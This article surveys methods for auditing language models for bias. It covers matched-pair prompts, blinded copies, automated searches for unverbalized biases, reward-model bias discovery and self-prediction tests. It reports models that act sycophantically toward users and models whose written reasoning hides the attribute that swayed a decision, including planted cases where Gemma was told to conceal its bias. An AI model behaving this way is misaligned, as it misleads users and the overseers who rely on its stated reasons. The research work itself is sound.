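Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model do most of the writing for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. The researchers, all at Anthropic, were testing the company's Claude 2.0. The writing model proposed 96 kinds of decision and drafted a template for each, a paragraph about a person with placeholders for age, race and gender. Each template ended in a yes-or-no question to which "yes" was meant to be the better answer for that person. The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70, on decisions from granting parole to going on a date. Combining nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each template, or 9,450 prompts in total.

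Instead of counting approvals, Tamkin and colleagues took the probability p that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes" and converted it to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% is a logit of 0, 73% is a logit of 1, and 95% is a logit of about 3. The scale stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%. A rise from 95% to 99% is about ten times as large in logits as a rise from 50% to 54%, so an attribute's influence can be visible even when the answer was already almost certain.

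Claude 2.0 leaned more towards "yes" for women, non-binary people and people of every non-white race in the study than for a 60-year-old white man, and more towards "no" for older people. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when a name implied these traits than when the prompt stated them. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their general direction.

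Human raters gave the test questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for being well written and sensible, but they saw only 135 filled-in questions, from 29 of the 70 templates.

### What the raters missed

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that most of these prompts were not properly matched. They took each group of five prompts that should have differed only in race, removed the word for race, corrected the articles, and compared the remaining text. It differed in 1,729 of 1,890 groups (91%).

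Some of the differences could easily sway a decision. In a scenario about military recruitment, a 60-year-old white woman was described as "elderly" and a Black woman of the same age as "young". In a scenario about a documentary prize, the version with a 30-year-old white man had no typing errors and the version with a 30-year-old Native American woman had five. Pronouns changed partway through about a quarter of the prompts about women and almost none of those about non-binary people.

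The probable cause is that Tamkin and colleagues had a language model fill in the templates, which a simple program could have done. They also told the model to fix "any minor issues with grammar or flow", which let it word each version a little differently. The results therefore mix the bias of the model that wrote the prompts with the bias of the model that answered them. If the first model calls one woman elderly and another young, and the second model prefers the young woman, the second model may have no racial bias.

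The raters' high marks are understandable, because a prompt that calls a 60-year-old recruit elderly looks sensible until someone compares it with the other versions. Reading prompts one at a time, however carefully, is therefore the wrong way to check a matched pair.

Christian and Mazor also discarded five scenarios entirely. In two of them, "yes" was the bad outcome, as when a company considers suspending somebody's account. In another, the gender described a therapist and the race described the patient. The fourth involved co-signing a stranger's mortgage, and in the fifth a figure-skating judge was considering changing a score that had already been announced. The researchers at Anthropic had reviewed every template for such problems, so a single human review is evidently not a reliable filter either.

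The findings about Claude 2.0 may still be right, since many of the differences are trivial. Christian and Mazor did not rerun that model, but two other models also favoured Black people in their corrected scenarios, which suggests that sloppy prompts do not fully explain the original result on race.

### The same scenarios with race and gender removed

For the corrected set, Christian and Mazor wrote one fixed text per scenario and used a program to insert the race, gender and matching pronouns. Combining 65 scenarios with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. They dropped age because too many combinations were absurd; one original prompt gave someone 100 years of experience. They also added 65 blinded baselines, which left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". The baselines show how the model answers without that information, so they can reveal a shift that affects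 every group.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Including race and gender moved the answer by an average of 1.34 logits for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely, a shift of 1.34 towards "yes" would raise its probability to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. These effects are large, but they don't necessarily change the decision. If the probability of "yes" started at 1%, a shift of 3.85 would raise it to only about 32%.

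The averages also count a move towards "yes" the same as a move towards "no". To find out whether particular groups gained, Christian and Mazor predicted each answer from the model's blinded answer, and found that adding race and gender improved the prediction for both models.

They then tried the obvious remedy of telling the model not to be biased. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer, in logits:

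| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information, and asking for exactly that answer moved them furthest. The last row is perhaps the most telling. The model was to judge only a correct redacted version of the scenario in the conversation, but details from earlier in the conversation still affected its answers.

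Tamkin and colleagues had reported that similar instructions worked well. Telling Claude 2.0 to ignore demographic details brought the average difference between groups close to zero, and the new answers had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. The two findings can both hold, since Christian and Mazor also saw most of the gaps between groups shrink. But a model can close those gaps by becoming more generous to everybody, and adding 5 logits to every answer would leave the correlation at exactly 1. That shift shows up only in a comparison with the blinded baseline. Which result matters more depends on the use. A lender worried about equal treatment would welcome the smaller gaps, but might not want a screener that approves more bad loans.

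Instructions could also overcorrect the bias. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men in all four racial groups, by 0.67 logits on average. When instructed to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

### Consulting a blinded copy

A language model can put a question about a job candidate to a copy of itself that never received certain information, whereas people cannot forget what they know. Christian and Mazor gave the two models they tested a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy. Comparing the copy's answer with the model's own gives a matched test of whether the information affected the answer in one real case.

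When the models could choose whether to use the tool, how often they used it depended on the instruction. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called its copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 24% of the time. When told not to discriminate, each did so 1% of the time or less. The redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but it left in a "he" or "she" in a third of its calls under the "ignore" instruction. Qwen left one in 78% of its calls.

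Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves for the main experiment and inserted the copy's answer into the conversation. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the blinded baseline than with any instruction alone or with no instruction, and no longer showed a significant preference for any group.

This is good evidence that the models will follow a blinded copy, but much weaker evidence that they can set one up. A lender who can delete race and gender from an application could also send the redacted version straight to the screener. A copy is also blind only to what somebody removed, so it can still respond to details such as membership in a women's football club.

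The extra step may be more useful for recording when a model overrules its copy. Christian and Mazor looked for such cases in a second experiment, on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over when to wash up. They always included both sides' accounts in full and changed only which one was the user's. This change moved GPT-4.1's support for a given side by 9.34 logits on average. Telling the model not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.94 logits.

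GPT-4.1 was given the verdict of a copy of itself that did not know which side was the user's. It followed the verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may be reading too much into the gap, because a model that simply combined its own leaning with the copy's answer would also follow the copy more often when the two agreed.

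GPT-4.1 also leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, which lowered its average. Christian and Mazor point out that a bias against one user does not make up for a bias towards another. The same problem arises when flips cancel out.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Christian and Mazor stated race and gender outright, but few real applications do. Many auditors change the name instead, and a name can suggest more than race and gender. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed ten volunteers 30 names from such an audit. The volunteers recognised the intended race every time. They also read the Black-sounding names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, but never the White-sounding names, and assumed that people with the Hispanic names were born abroad in 95% of ratings. Ten volunteers are too few for precise figures, but the pattern is clear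 enough. If a screener approves Emily Walsh and rejects Lakisha Washington, it may be responding to race, class or both.

Choosing names more carefully solves only part of the problem. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), people associate the names that highly educated mothers choose less strongly with a racial group. An auditor who picks Black names without the class signal may therefore lose some of the racial signal too. This seems to have happened to Tamkin and colleagues, whose raters linked the Black names to the intended race only 58% of the time. The researchers suspect that this is partly why those names had so little effect on Claude 2.0.

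Names also go in and out of fashion. Swapping Harold for Jayden makes an applicant sound two generations younger, so a model that prefers one of them might be responding to age. This problem is easier to fix, because the prompt can state the age directly. Tamkin and colleagues gave it as a number even in the prompts that used names, so the model had little need to infer it from the name.

An audit's outcome can depend on how the prompts indicate a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a study in which Tonneau and colleagues compared different ways to indicate the same group, using 14.8 million prompts. The apparent bias varied in size and sometimes in direction. The paper also cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant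 after correction for the number of tests.

Some edits change almost every detail of a test input. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had language models invent a character for each gender, race or political outlook and then make a decision as that character, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood. One character was Clara, a 42-year-old woman with two children at home. If the female characters evacuate more often than the male ones, the children may be the reason. The design can show the combined effect of what a model associates with women and how it acts on those associations, but it cannot isolate the effect of the word "woman".

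Even a one-word edit may change the length of the text or introduce a rare word. To guard against this, Bellibatlu and colleagues give every version the same number of words, and their test kit includes control versions with a meaningless attribute or an unusual word. If the control versions change as many decisions as changing the race does, race is probably not the explanation.

### Equal decisions, unequal reasons

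A target can also give both versions the same decision and still rely on a stereotype. Suppose the loan screener approves a married woman because it assumes her husband will help with the repayments, and approves the matching man because of his salary. The pair is not discordant, and a thousand more like it would give an effect size of zero. The bias is visible in these pairs only if the assumption appears in the written reasoning. Even if it doesn't, the stereotype should still affect decisions about unmarried applicants, because an unmarried woman has no husband to help with the repayments. An auditor who suspects the stereotype can therefore test whether unmarried women do worse than matching unmarried men.

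Equal decisions may also just mean that the cases were easy. An applicant whose income is ten times what the lender requires will probably get the loan whichever detail is edited. For this reason, Morla and colleagues made borderline cases the largest group in their test set. An auditor who can see the target's probabilities can also compare those, since they may shift even when the decision stays the same.

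Other kinds of test can suggest which details to vary in matched pairs. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that show little bias when researchers ask about it directly, but sort words along stereotyped lines in an association test. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that a model may link a surname with elite universities and still not favour that surname when it has to choose. An association is therefore a reason to write matched pairs, which are needed to test whether it affects the model's decisions.

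### Cause, fairness and mechanism

If two applications differ only in the sentence about religion, and their acceptance rates differ by more than chance would explain, that sentence caused the difference. Few other audits support a causal claim this directly. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues note, swapping a description tests how the system responds to the description, and does not simulate the same person with a different background. A real applicant from another religion might live elsewhere, work in another trade and write a different application, all of which the pair holds fixed.

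Showing that a detail caused a difference also doesn't settle whether the difference is unfair. *What's in a Name?* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that gives more conservative investment advice to racial minorities. If race is correlated with wealth, minorities might end up better off than under a model that gave everyone the same advice. In medicine, some differences are correct because a patient's age or sex can change the right treatment. Bellibatlu and colleagues list such combinations of attribute and decision in advance and exclude them from any claim of bias. This is a sensible precaution because it is easy to justify a difference after seeing it.

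Like any black-box test, a matched pair also doesn't show why the scores differ. The sentence about religion might change the screener's estimate of the applicant's honesty, or it might trigger a habit, learned in training, of being careful around minorities. Either could produce the same 3-point difference, but they might need different fixes.

A matched pair tests only the attribute the auditor thought to vary. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions, while cues about authority changed 5.8%. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed the larger effect.

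## Searching for biases nobody has listed

An auditor can test whether religion affects loan approvals with one set of matched pairs and one statistical test. Finding out which attributes affect approvals takes more work, because someone first has to think of candidates, such as the applicant's occupation, the purpose of the loan and the writing style, all of which an application also reveals. Testing many candidates also makes it likely that some will seem to matter by chance.

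### A person steering a language model

An early tool of this kind, AdaTest, has a language model write test inputs while a person decides which ones to keep. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) defines a test as an input plus an expectation about the output. One test for a program that rates text as positive, neutral or negative is that it should not rate "I am a racial minority" as negative.

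The person starts with a topic and a few tests, all of which the target may pass. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 (an early OpenAI language model) writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs these on the target and sorts them by how close the target comes to failing. The person reads only the top few and throws out the invalid ones. For example, "I am tired of being silenced" is negative, so a negative rating is not a failure. The remaining tests go into the next prompt, which pushes GPT-3 towards valid and difficult inputs.

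One tester began with "This is not good", which a commercial program gave a zero probability of being positive. A suggested sentence about pizza scored 0.28, and one about Thai escargot scored 0.6. The program finally rated "I didn't think the eggs were very good" as positive with 0.94 confidence.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool that relies on people to think of the tests. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as by writing tests by hand. Microsoft, where AdaTest was developed, also gave it to a team that had spent three months building and testing a program to spot tasks in meeting notes. Within an hour, two members of the team found kinds of failure they had never thought to test for, such as errors on sentences that begin with "While we wait for the manufacturer".

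AdaTest is better at finding surprising failures within a topic than at finding surprising topics, because a person usually chooses where to start. It also produces individual failing inputs, so an auditor still needs matched pairs to show that an attribute systematically shifts the target's decisions.

### From 30 applications to 256 candidates

Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan-screening task has served as the running example, automated the whole search. They looked for unverbalized biases, which are biases that the target's written reasoning does not give as a reason for its decision. An attribute has to meet two conditions to count:

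1. McNemar's test shows a significant effect on the target's decisions.
2. The target's reasoning gives the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the discordant pairs.

Repeating a detail from the application does not count as giving it as a reason. For the sentence about religion, the figure was 12.4%.

On the loan task, the search goes as follows:

1. **Cluster the inputs.** A program groups the 2,500 applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
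2. **Propose attributes.** OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and lists attributes that might sway a decision. It also writes an instruction for adding each attribute to an application and another for removing it. It never sees the target's answers.
3. **Write the pairs.** A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows the instructions to write a positive and a negative version of each application.
4. **Discard confounded attributes.** GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per attribute from 1 to 5 on whether anything else changed that could affect the decision. At least 75% of the pairs must score 4 or 5.
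5. **Drop what the target openly cites.** The target judges a sample of unedited applications. If its reasoning gives an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of them, the attribute is out.
6. **Test in stages.** The target judges 200 pairs for each remaining attribute, and the sample doubles at each stage. The 30% limit now applies to the discordant pairs.
7. **Stop early.** Testing ends for an attribute when the evidence is already overwhelming, or when the chance of ever reaching significance has fallen below 1%.

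With Claude Sonnet 4 as the target, this left three biases out of 256 candidates:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (proposed by o3) | | 256 |
| Duplicate of another attribute | 65 | 191 |
| Confounded pairs | 39 | 152 |
| Cited in ordinary answers | 68 | 84 |
| Cited when the decision flipped | 59 | 25 |
| No significant effect | 22 | 3 |

All three favoured minority applicants. One was the religion effect of 3.7 percentage points, and the other two concerned race and ethnicity.

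### Correcting for many tests

Suppose an auditor tests 20 attributes that have no effect, using the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the auditor has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, just under 5%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, 84 attributes reached the testing stage, so the threshold was about 0.0006. Without the correction, 84 harmless attributes would produce about four false alarms. The religion effect had a p-value of about 0.0000009, far below the corrected threshold.

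Testing in stages creates a similar problem, because each additional test of the data is another chance for a false positive. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore require much stronger evidence in the early stages. If the final threshold were 0.05, their rule would require a p-value below about 0.0001 after a quarter of the data and below 0.006 after half. Stopping early still saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost about $5,000, or $97 per reported bias.

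A strict threshold also misses real effects. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, a test at a threshold of 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.1 points. At a threshold of 0.001, the effect must be 4.6 points to have the same chance of being detected. The median effect in the study was 3.1 points, so other biases of that size may well have gone undetected.

Arcuschin and colleagues say their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds for this reason. The number of biases they found seems to be a lower bound, but the reported sizes are, if anything, likely to be too high. A small real effect passes a strict threshold mainly in samples where chance has exaggerated it.

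### What the search found

The study covered seven models and three tasks: approving loans, admitting university applicants, and choosing candidates to interview for a software engineering job. It reported 52 unverbalized biases, with effects between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points.

One of the largest effects was Claude Sonnet 4's preference for loan applicants from ethnic minorities. In one pair of applications, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 asked for a motorcycle loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him, writing that the income was implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

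The direction of such effects was consistent. Across six of the seven models, all 22 gender biases favoured women and all 21 biases concerning race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. (The seventh, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, had only three reported biases.) But the search often tested one bias in several ways, for instance by changing a pronoun and then a first name, so these 43 findings are not independent. The 22 gender biases come from only 12 combinations of model and task.

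The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study favoured White-sounding names, so these models have the opposite bias. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they have no direct evidence for this. Researchers could test it by comparing a model before and after that training, or by varying the occupation, since the hiring task used only one.

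For a search that starts without a list, the results are surprisingly familiar. Of the 52 biases, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which any auditor would have thought to test. This is reassuring about the method, since other researchers had already found gender and race biases by hand on the same résumés. But only six findings, on three attributes, are new:

- **Spanish ability.** QwQ-32B, an open Chinese model, chose candidates for interview 4.0 points more often when the résumé mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job did not call for.
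- **English proficiency.** Both of Google's Gemma 3 models and its Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more loans when the application had no grammatical errors.
- **Formal tone.** Both Gemma models also preferred applications in formal language.

The Spanish effect might reflect a bias toward bilingual candidates or toward a particular ethnic group. To find out which, the researchers also tested French, German and Mandarin on four models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German made little difference. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. These results hint at an ethnic component, but each comparison used just 200 pairs, and none of the effects passed the full procedure. The four models also did not include QwQ-32B, the only model with a reported Spanish bias.

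The new biases did not carry over consistently to other tasks either. In hiring, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 percentage points, far more than any effect on the official list. The search left this effect out because the model openly cited good English in 79% of its answers.

A model with a short list of unverbalized biases may still have many biases. In university admissions, the check on ordinary answers removed 69 of the 79 attributes for Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentions demographics more than the other models do, and the study reported no biases for it. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Under the study's definition, even this counts as citing the attribute as a reason, so a model could escape detection by mentioning every sensitive detail and then dismissing it. A lender should therefore also read the list of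 attributes that the model cited.

### Eighty planted cases

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the search on planted biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loan applications based on one of 20 attributes. They tested each attribute in both directions, telling the model to hide the bias from its written reasoning in half the cases and to state it openly in the other half, for a total of 80 cases.

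The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), identified the direction of each one correctly, and filtered out all 40 overt ones, as it should have. In the six misses, the judge wrongly decided that the reasoning had cited the attribute, usually because related words appeared in an ordinary discussion of finances.

This is good evidence that the testing and filtering steps work, at least for strong biases. The model had instructions to "always" approve or reject, whereas most natural biases in the study changed a few percent of decisions. The planted attributes also came from the search's own list of candidates, so the check could not show whether o3 would have proposed them.

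### Discarded attributes and unstable results

The check for confounded pairs removed 235 of the 556 candidate biases across the three tasks (42%), and nearly two-thirds of those in hiring. Age was removed because the instruction for making an applicant seem older was to add jobs from twenty years ago, which also made the applicant more experienced. To vary the prestige of an applicant's education, the writing model replaced a community college with Harvard, but it often changed a two-year qualification into a bachelor's degree as well.

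Discarding these pairs was right, but it left the attributes untested. A better instruction could have made some of them testable. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, varied age by stating it as a number. An auditor who sees no mention of age in the results might conclude that age doesn't affect the target's responses, when the search never tested it.

For 17 of the 52 reported biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, even though these effects passed a much stricter threshold. This is probably because the researchers used the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two separate groups and ignores the pairing. For the religion effect, their interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points. Judging by the p-value, an interval that used the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.2. The wide intervals are therefore weak evidence that a third of the biases are not real.

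Variation between runs is a better reason for caution. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B. All five runs found a gender bias, and four found the biases for good English and formal tone. Only two found a bias for minority applicants. No run contradicted another, so the main danger is missing a bias. If a single run has a 40% chance of finding a particular bias, three independent runs have a 78% chance of finding it, though the extra tests require a stricter threshold.

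Another of their experiments shows that attributes missing from the reported biases can affect decisions as much as those listed. They took nine attributes from the hiring task, wrote three new sets of pairs, and ran them all on Gemma 3 12B without stopping early. The four attributes previously reported as biases shifted the interview rate by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the five unreported ones, such as willingness to relocate.

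### The search tests only what the proposer suggests

More data and better statistics would help with most of these problems, but not with an attribute that nobody proposes. In this search, o3 proposes the attributes. If it doesn't propose one, no model writes pairs to test the target on it, and the report contains nothing about it. The published tables use "n.s." both for attributes that had no significant effect and for attributes that o3 never proposed in that run.

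Human auditors also overlook things, so the argument applies to anyone who works from a list of guesses. But there are reasons to expect a language model's omissions to follow a pattern. The prompt asks o3 what might influence "a malicious or biased human", which naturally leads to prejudices that people have already written about. A language model may also respond to things that no human prejudice would suggest, such as the spacing between words. And because o3 sees only the applications, nothing strange in the target's decisions can prompt a new idea. (The advantage is that o3 cannot pick attributes to fit chance patterns in those decisions.)

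Running the proposer again may not help much. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reports that separate sessions of a language model tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people. Using another company's model may not be enough either, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) links the lack of variety to common training practices, including training on synthetic data. If the proposer and the target learned from similar material, they may share an assumption that the proposer therefore doesn't suggest testing. But these studies concern idea generation in general, and nobody has yet shown how many biases an audit misses for this reason.

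### Adding people's suggestions

The simplest solution is to let people add attributes to the list, which requires no change to the later steps of the search. Arcuschin and colleagues did this when they tested French, German and Mandarin.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that different people think of different things to test. The researchers extended AdaTest so that users could ask for particular kinds of test, and had six employees of a technology company try it for half an hour each. The participants created 27 topics, of which only two overlapped. One participant noticed a child's maths textbook nearby and started asking arithmetic questions. Others found errors involving Catholicism, abortion and gun control, on which earlier research had reported little.

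Three of the six participants tested a question-answering program built on GPT-3. GPT-3 also generated the suggested tests, so this was partly a self-audit. People wrote the tests that exposed more than a third of the failures. The low overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because the other three participants had a different task, and three people can easily choose different topics.

Language models can sometimes do this as well as people. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots*, showed crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 some confident mistakes by a text classifier. Both wrote hypotheses about the cause, extended these to possible new weaknesses, and wrote training examples to match. Retraining the classifier reduced confident mistakes by an average of 19.5% with GPT-3.5's examples and 16.8% with the crowdworkers'. GPT-3.5 also cost far less. But these averages don't show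 whether the two found the same weaknesses, and a person who suggests only one attribute is still valuable if no model would have suggested it.

The auditor's choice of people to ask also matters. Ribeiro and Lundberg had progressives and conservatives write harmless political comments that a toxicity filter might wrongly flag. Members of the relevant group accepted comments by fellow members about twice as often as comments by people writing as if they belonged to it. A lender that adds suggestions from its own staff may therefore still miss what an immigrant or a seasonal worker would think of first.

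Better prompts might make some of this unnecessary. Deng and colleagues found that combining prompting strategies made a model's ideas more varied than people's. However, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that language models playing human writers produced less varied sets of metaphors than any group of real people, and came close only by writing less fluently. Neither study tested whether models could suggest biases in a loan screener, where a useful suggestion has to be both unusual and true of the screener.

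### Letting the candidates evolve

The other approach is to use test results to guide the next round of proposals, much as AdaTest does with individual inputs. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) applied this to a reward model, which scores responses for use in training. They looked for attributes that the reward model favored and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavored.

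A language model reads sample responses with their scores and proposes attributes that seem to go with high scores. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute. The search keeps the attributes that do best on both measures, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats the process. Unlike o3 in the loan study, the model proposing attributes can react to what the target does.

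The search discovered that the reward model often preferred responses with three spaces between words. It got there in four steps:

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 |

The reward model penalized the first two attributes, but the judge penalized them strongly enough for the search to keep them. Probably nobody would have listed triple spaces as a likely bias, so this result answers the coverage argument. But the whole series of attributes began with one sample response that happened to contain a typing error. In a separate experiment with planted biases, Wang and colleagues confirmed that the first round could propose only attributes present in at least some of the samples.

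They also compared deeper searches with a single wide round that proposed the same total number of candidates. The deepest search did best, though they ran each version only once. The full search found candidates in 7 of 20 topics, and the researchers do not think it was exhaustive.

Repeated rounds can also narrow a search. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard evolutionary searches with language models steadily lose variety across a wide range of scientific problems, because each round builds on the best candidates so far. A related problem appears when a model designs its own follow-up tests. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues had eleven language models guess a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether they fitted. The models often proposed sequences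 that would confirm their current guess. Giving them instructions designed for people, such as to consider counterexamples, raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

It is also hard to know when such a search is finished. *BiasScope* (2026) starts from a list of known biases in models that act as judges, uses a second model to find more, and describes the list as expanding and converging by itself. But a list can stop growing either because the judge has no more biases or because the second model can't find the ones that remain. If repeating the search with a different second model turns up new biases, the first one missed some. If it turns up none, both may still have missed the same ones.

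## Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

A search for unknown biases can take thousands of test inputs, and asking the target directly would take far less effort. A lender could show the loan screener an application and ask whether its decision would change if the applicant belonged to another religion. The answer is a self-report, a model's statement about its own behaviour, and the lender can check it by running both versions of the application.

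The lender's question tests self-modelling, the ability to predict one's own behaviour by any means. Recognising bias in a text is a different ability, because the text can come from anyone. Introspection also requires the prediction to draw on information inside the model that outside observers lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this privileged access to hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour.

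A model could spot every prejudiced sentence in a newspaper and still fail to predict that religion affects its loan decisions, because the applications themselves contain no prejudice. It could also model itself correctly without introspection, predicting the effect only because its training data described similar effects in other models.

### Recognising bias in a text

Early research on this subject concerned recognition. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, showed language models a text such as "I'm going to hunt you down!" and asked whether it contained a threat. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

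p(y | x) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Here x is the text and y is the attribute, such as a threat. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 6% and "No" 2%, the estimate is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 75%. The calculation excludes the other 92%, which belongs to words that don't answer the question.

Schick and colleagues tested whether models could recognise six attributes in text, taking the correct answers from Perspective API, an automated service that scores text for toxicity. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did no better than chance. The largest version averaged 72.7% accuracy, and T5, a Google model about seven times as large, reached 87.3%. Schick and colleagues called this ability self-diagnosis, but GPT-2 had written all the texts, so T5 was diagnosing another model's writing. The test was also fairly easy, because it used only the texts that Perspective API had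 scored highest and lowest on each attribute.

In *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) used the same formula on 1,209 Reddit comments. They asked GPT-Neo, an open model, whether each comment contained bias. It was right 42.1% of the time, while answering "No" to everything would have scored 51%. Its best result was 53.0%, with a prompt that included worked examples but not the question.

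GPT-Neo was nearly as large as the largest GPT-2, so size doesn't explain the gap. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the human-written comments were harder. They also asked about "bias" in general instead of naming an attribute, and counted any probability above 50% as a "Yes". Schick and colleagues had used 2,000 extra examples to choose a cut-off, which helps a model that leans towards one answer. Today's models are much stronger than these, but even if a model recognised bias perfectly, a lender could not learn from that how the screener treats the lender's own applicants.

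### Checking a prediction against behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested self-modelling directly. Their basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target on a prompt, several times if possible, and record its most common answer.
2. Edit the prompt, run the target again, and see whether the most common answer has changed.
3. In a separate conversation, show the target both prompts and ask whether its answer would change.
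4. Compare the prediction with what happened.

The target's own behaviour supplies the correct answer, so this procedure works even for questions on which people disagree. The prompts came from four existing tests, covering school mathematics, programming, harmful requests and social stereotypes. The main benchmark has nine tasks:

| Task | Question for the target |
|---|---|
| Flip decision | Will this edit change your answer? |
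| Flip rate | How likely is this edit to change your answer? |
| Perturbation choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change it? |
| Component attribution | Which part of the prompt, if removed, would change it most? |
| Edit proposal | Can you write an edit that would change it? |
| Output prediction | What will you answer? |
| Feature rate | How often will your answers have a certain feature? |
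| Self-accuracy | How likely are you to be right? |
| Confidence recall | How confident did you say you were earlier? |

Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1. For a probability, the score is 1 − (r − g)², where r is the reported probability and g is the measured one. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions. Only one of five samples used them, so its score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48.

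These raw scores can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting "no flip", without distinguishing one edit from another. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which knows how the target behaves on average but ignores the individual prompt:

skill = score − dummy predictor's score

Always predicting "no flip" then has a skill of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. If half of the edits changed the answer, always predicting "no flip" would score 0.50, and a model that scored 0.80 would have a skill of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

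DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147. Even this low score may overstate how well it predicts itself, because the dummy predictor automatically scores 0 on two of the nine tasks, output prediction and edit proposal. The smaller model Qwen3-8B had skills of 0.489 and 0.572 on these two tasks but averaged about −0.01 on the other seven. An edit proposal can also succeed without self-knowledge. In a training example, a model changed a question about a society's first annual exhibition to ask about its second, which would change almost anyone's answer.

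However, some of the failures may be unavoidable. The comparison of 18 models ran each prompt only once, and some of the models always answer with a degree of randomness. Some of their answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same, and even a model with perfect self-knowledge could not have predicted those changes.

### An arithmetic problem with a misleading note

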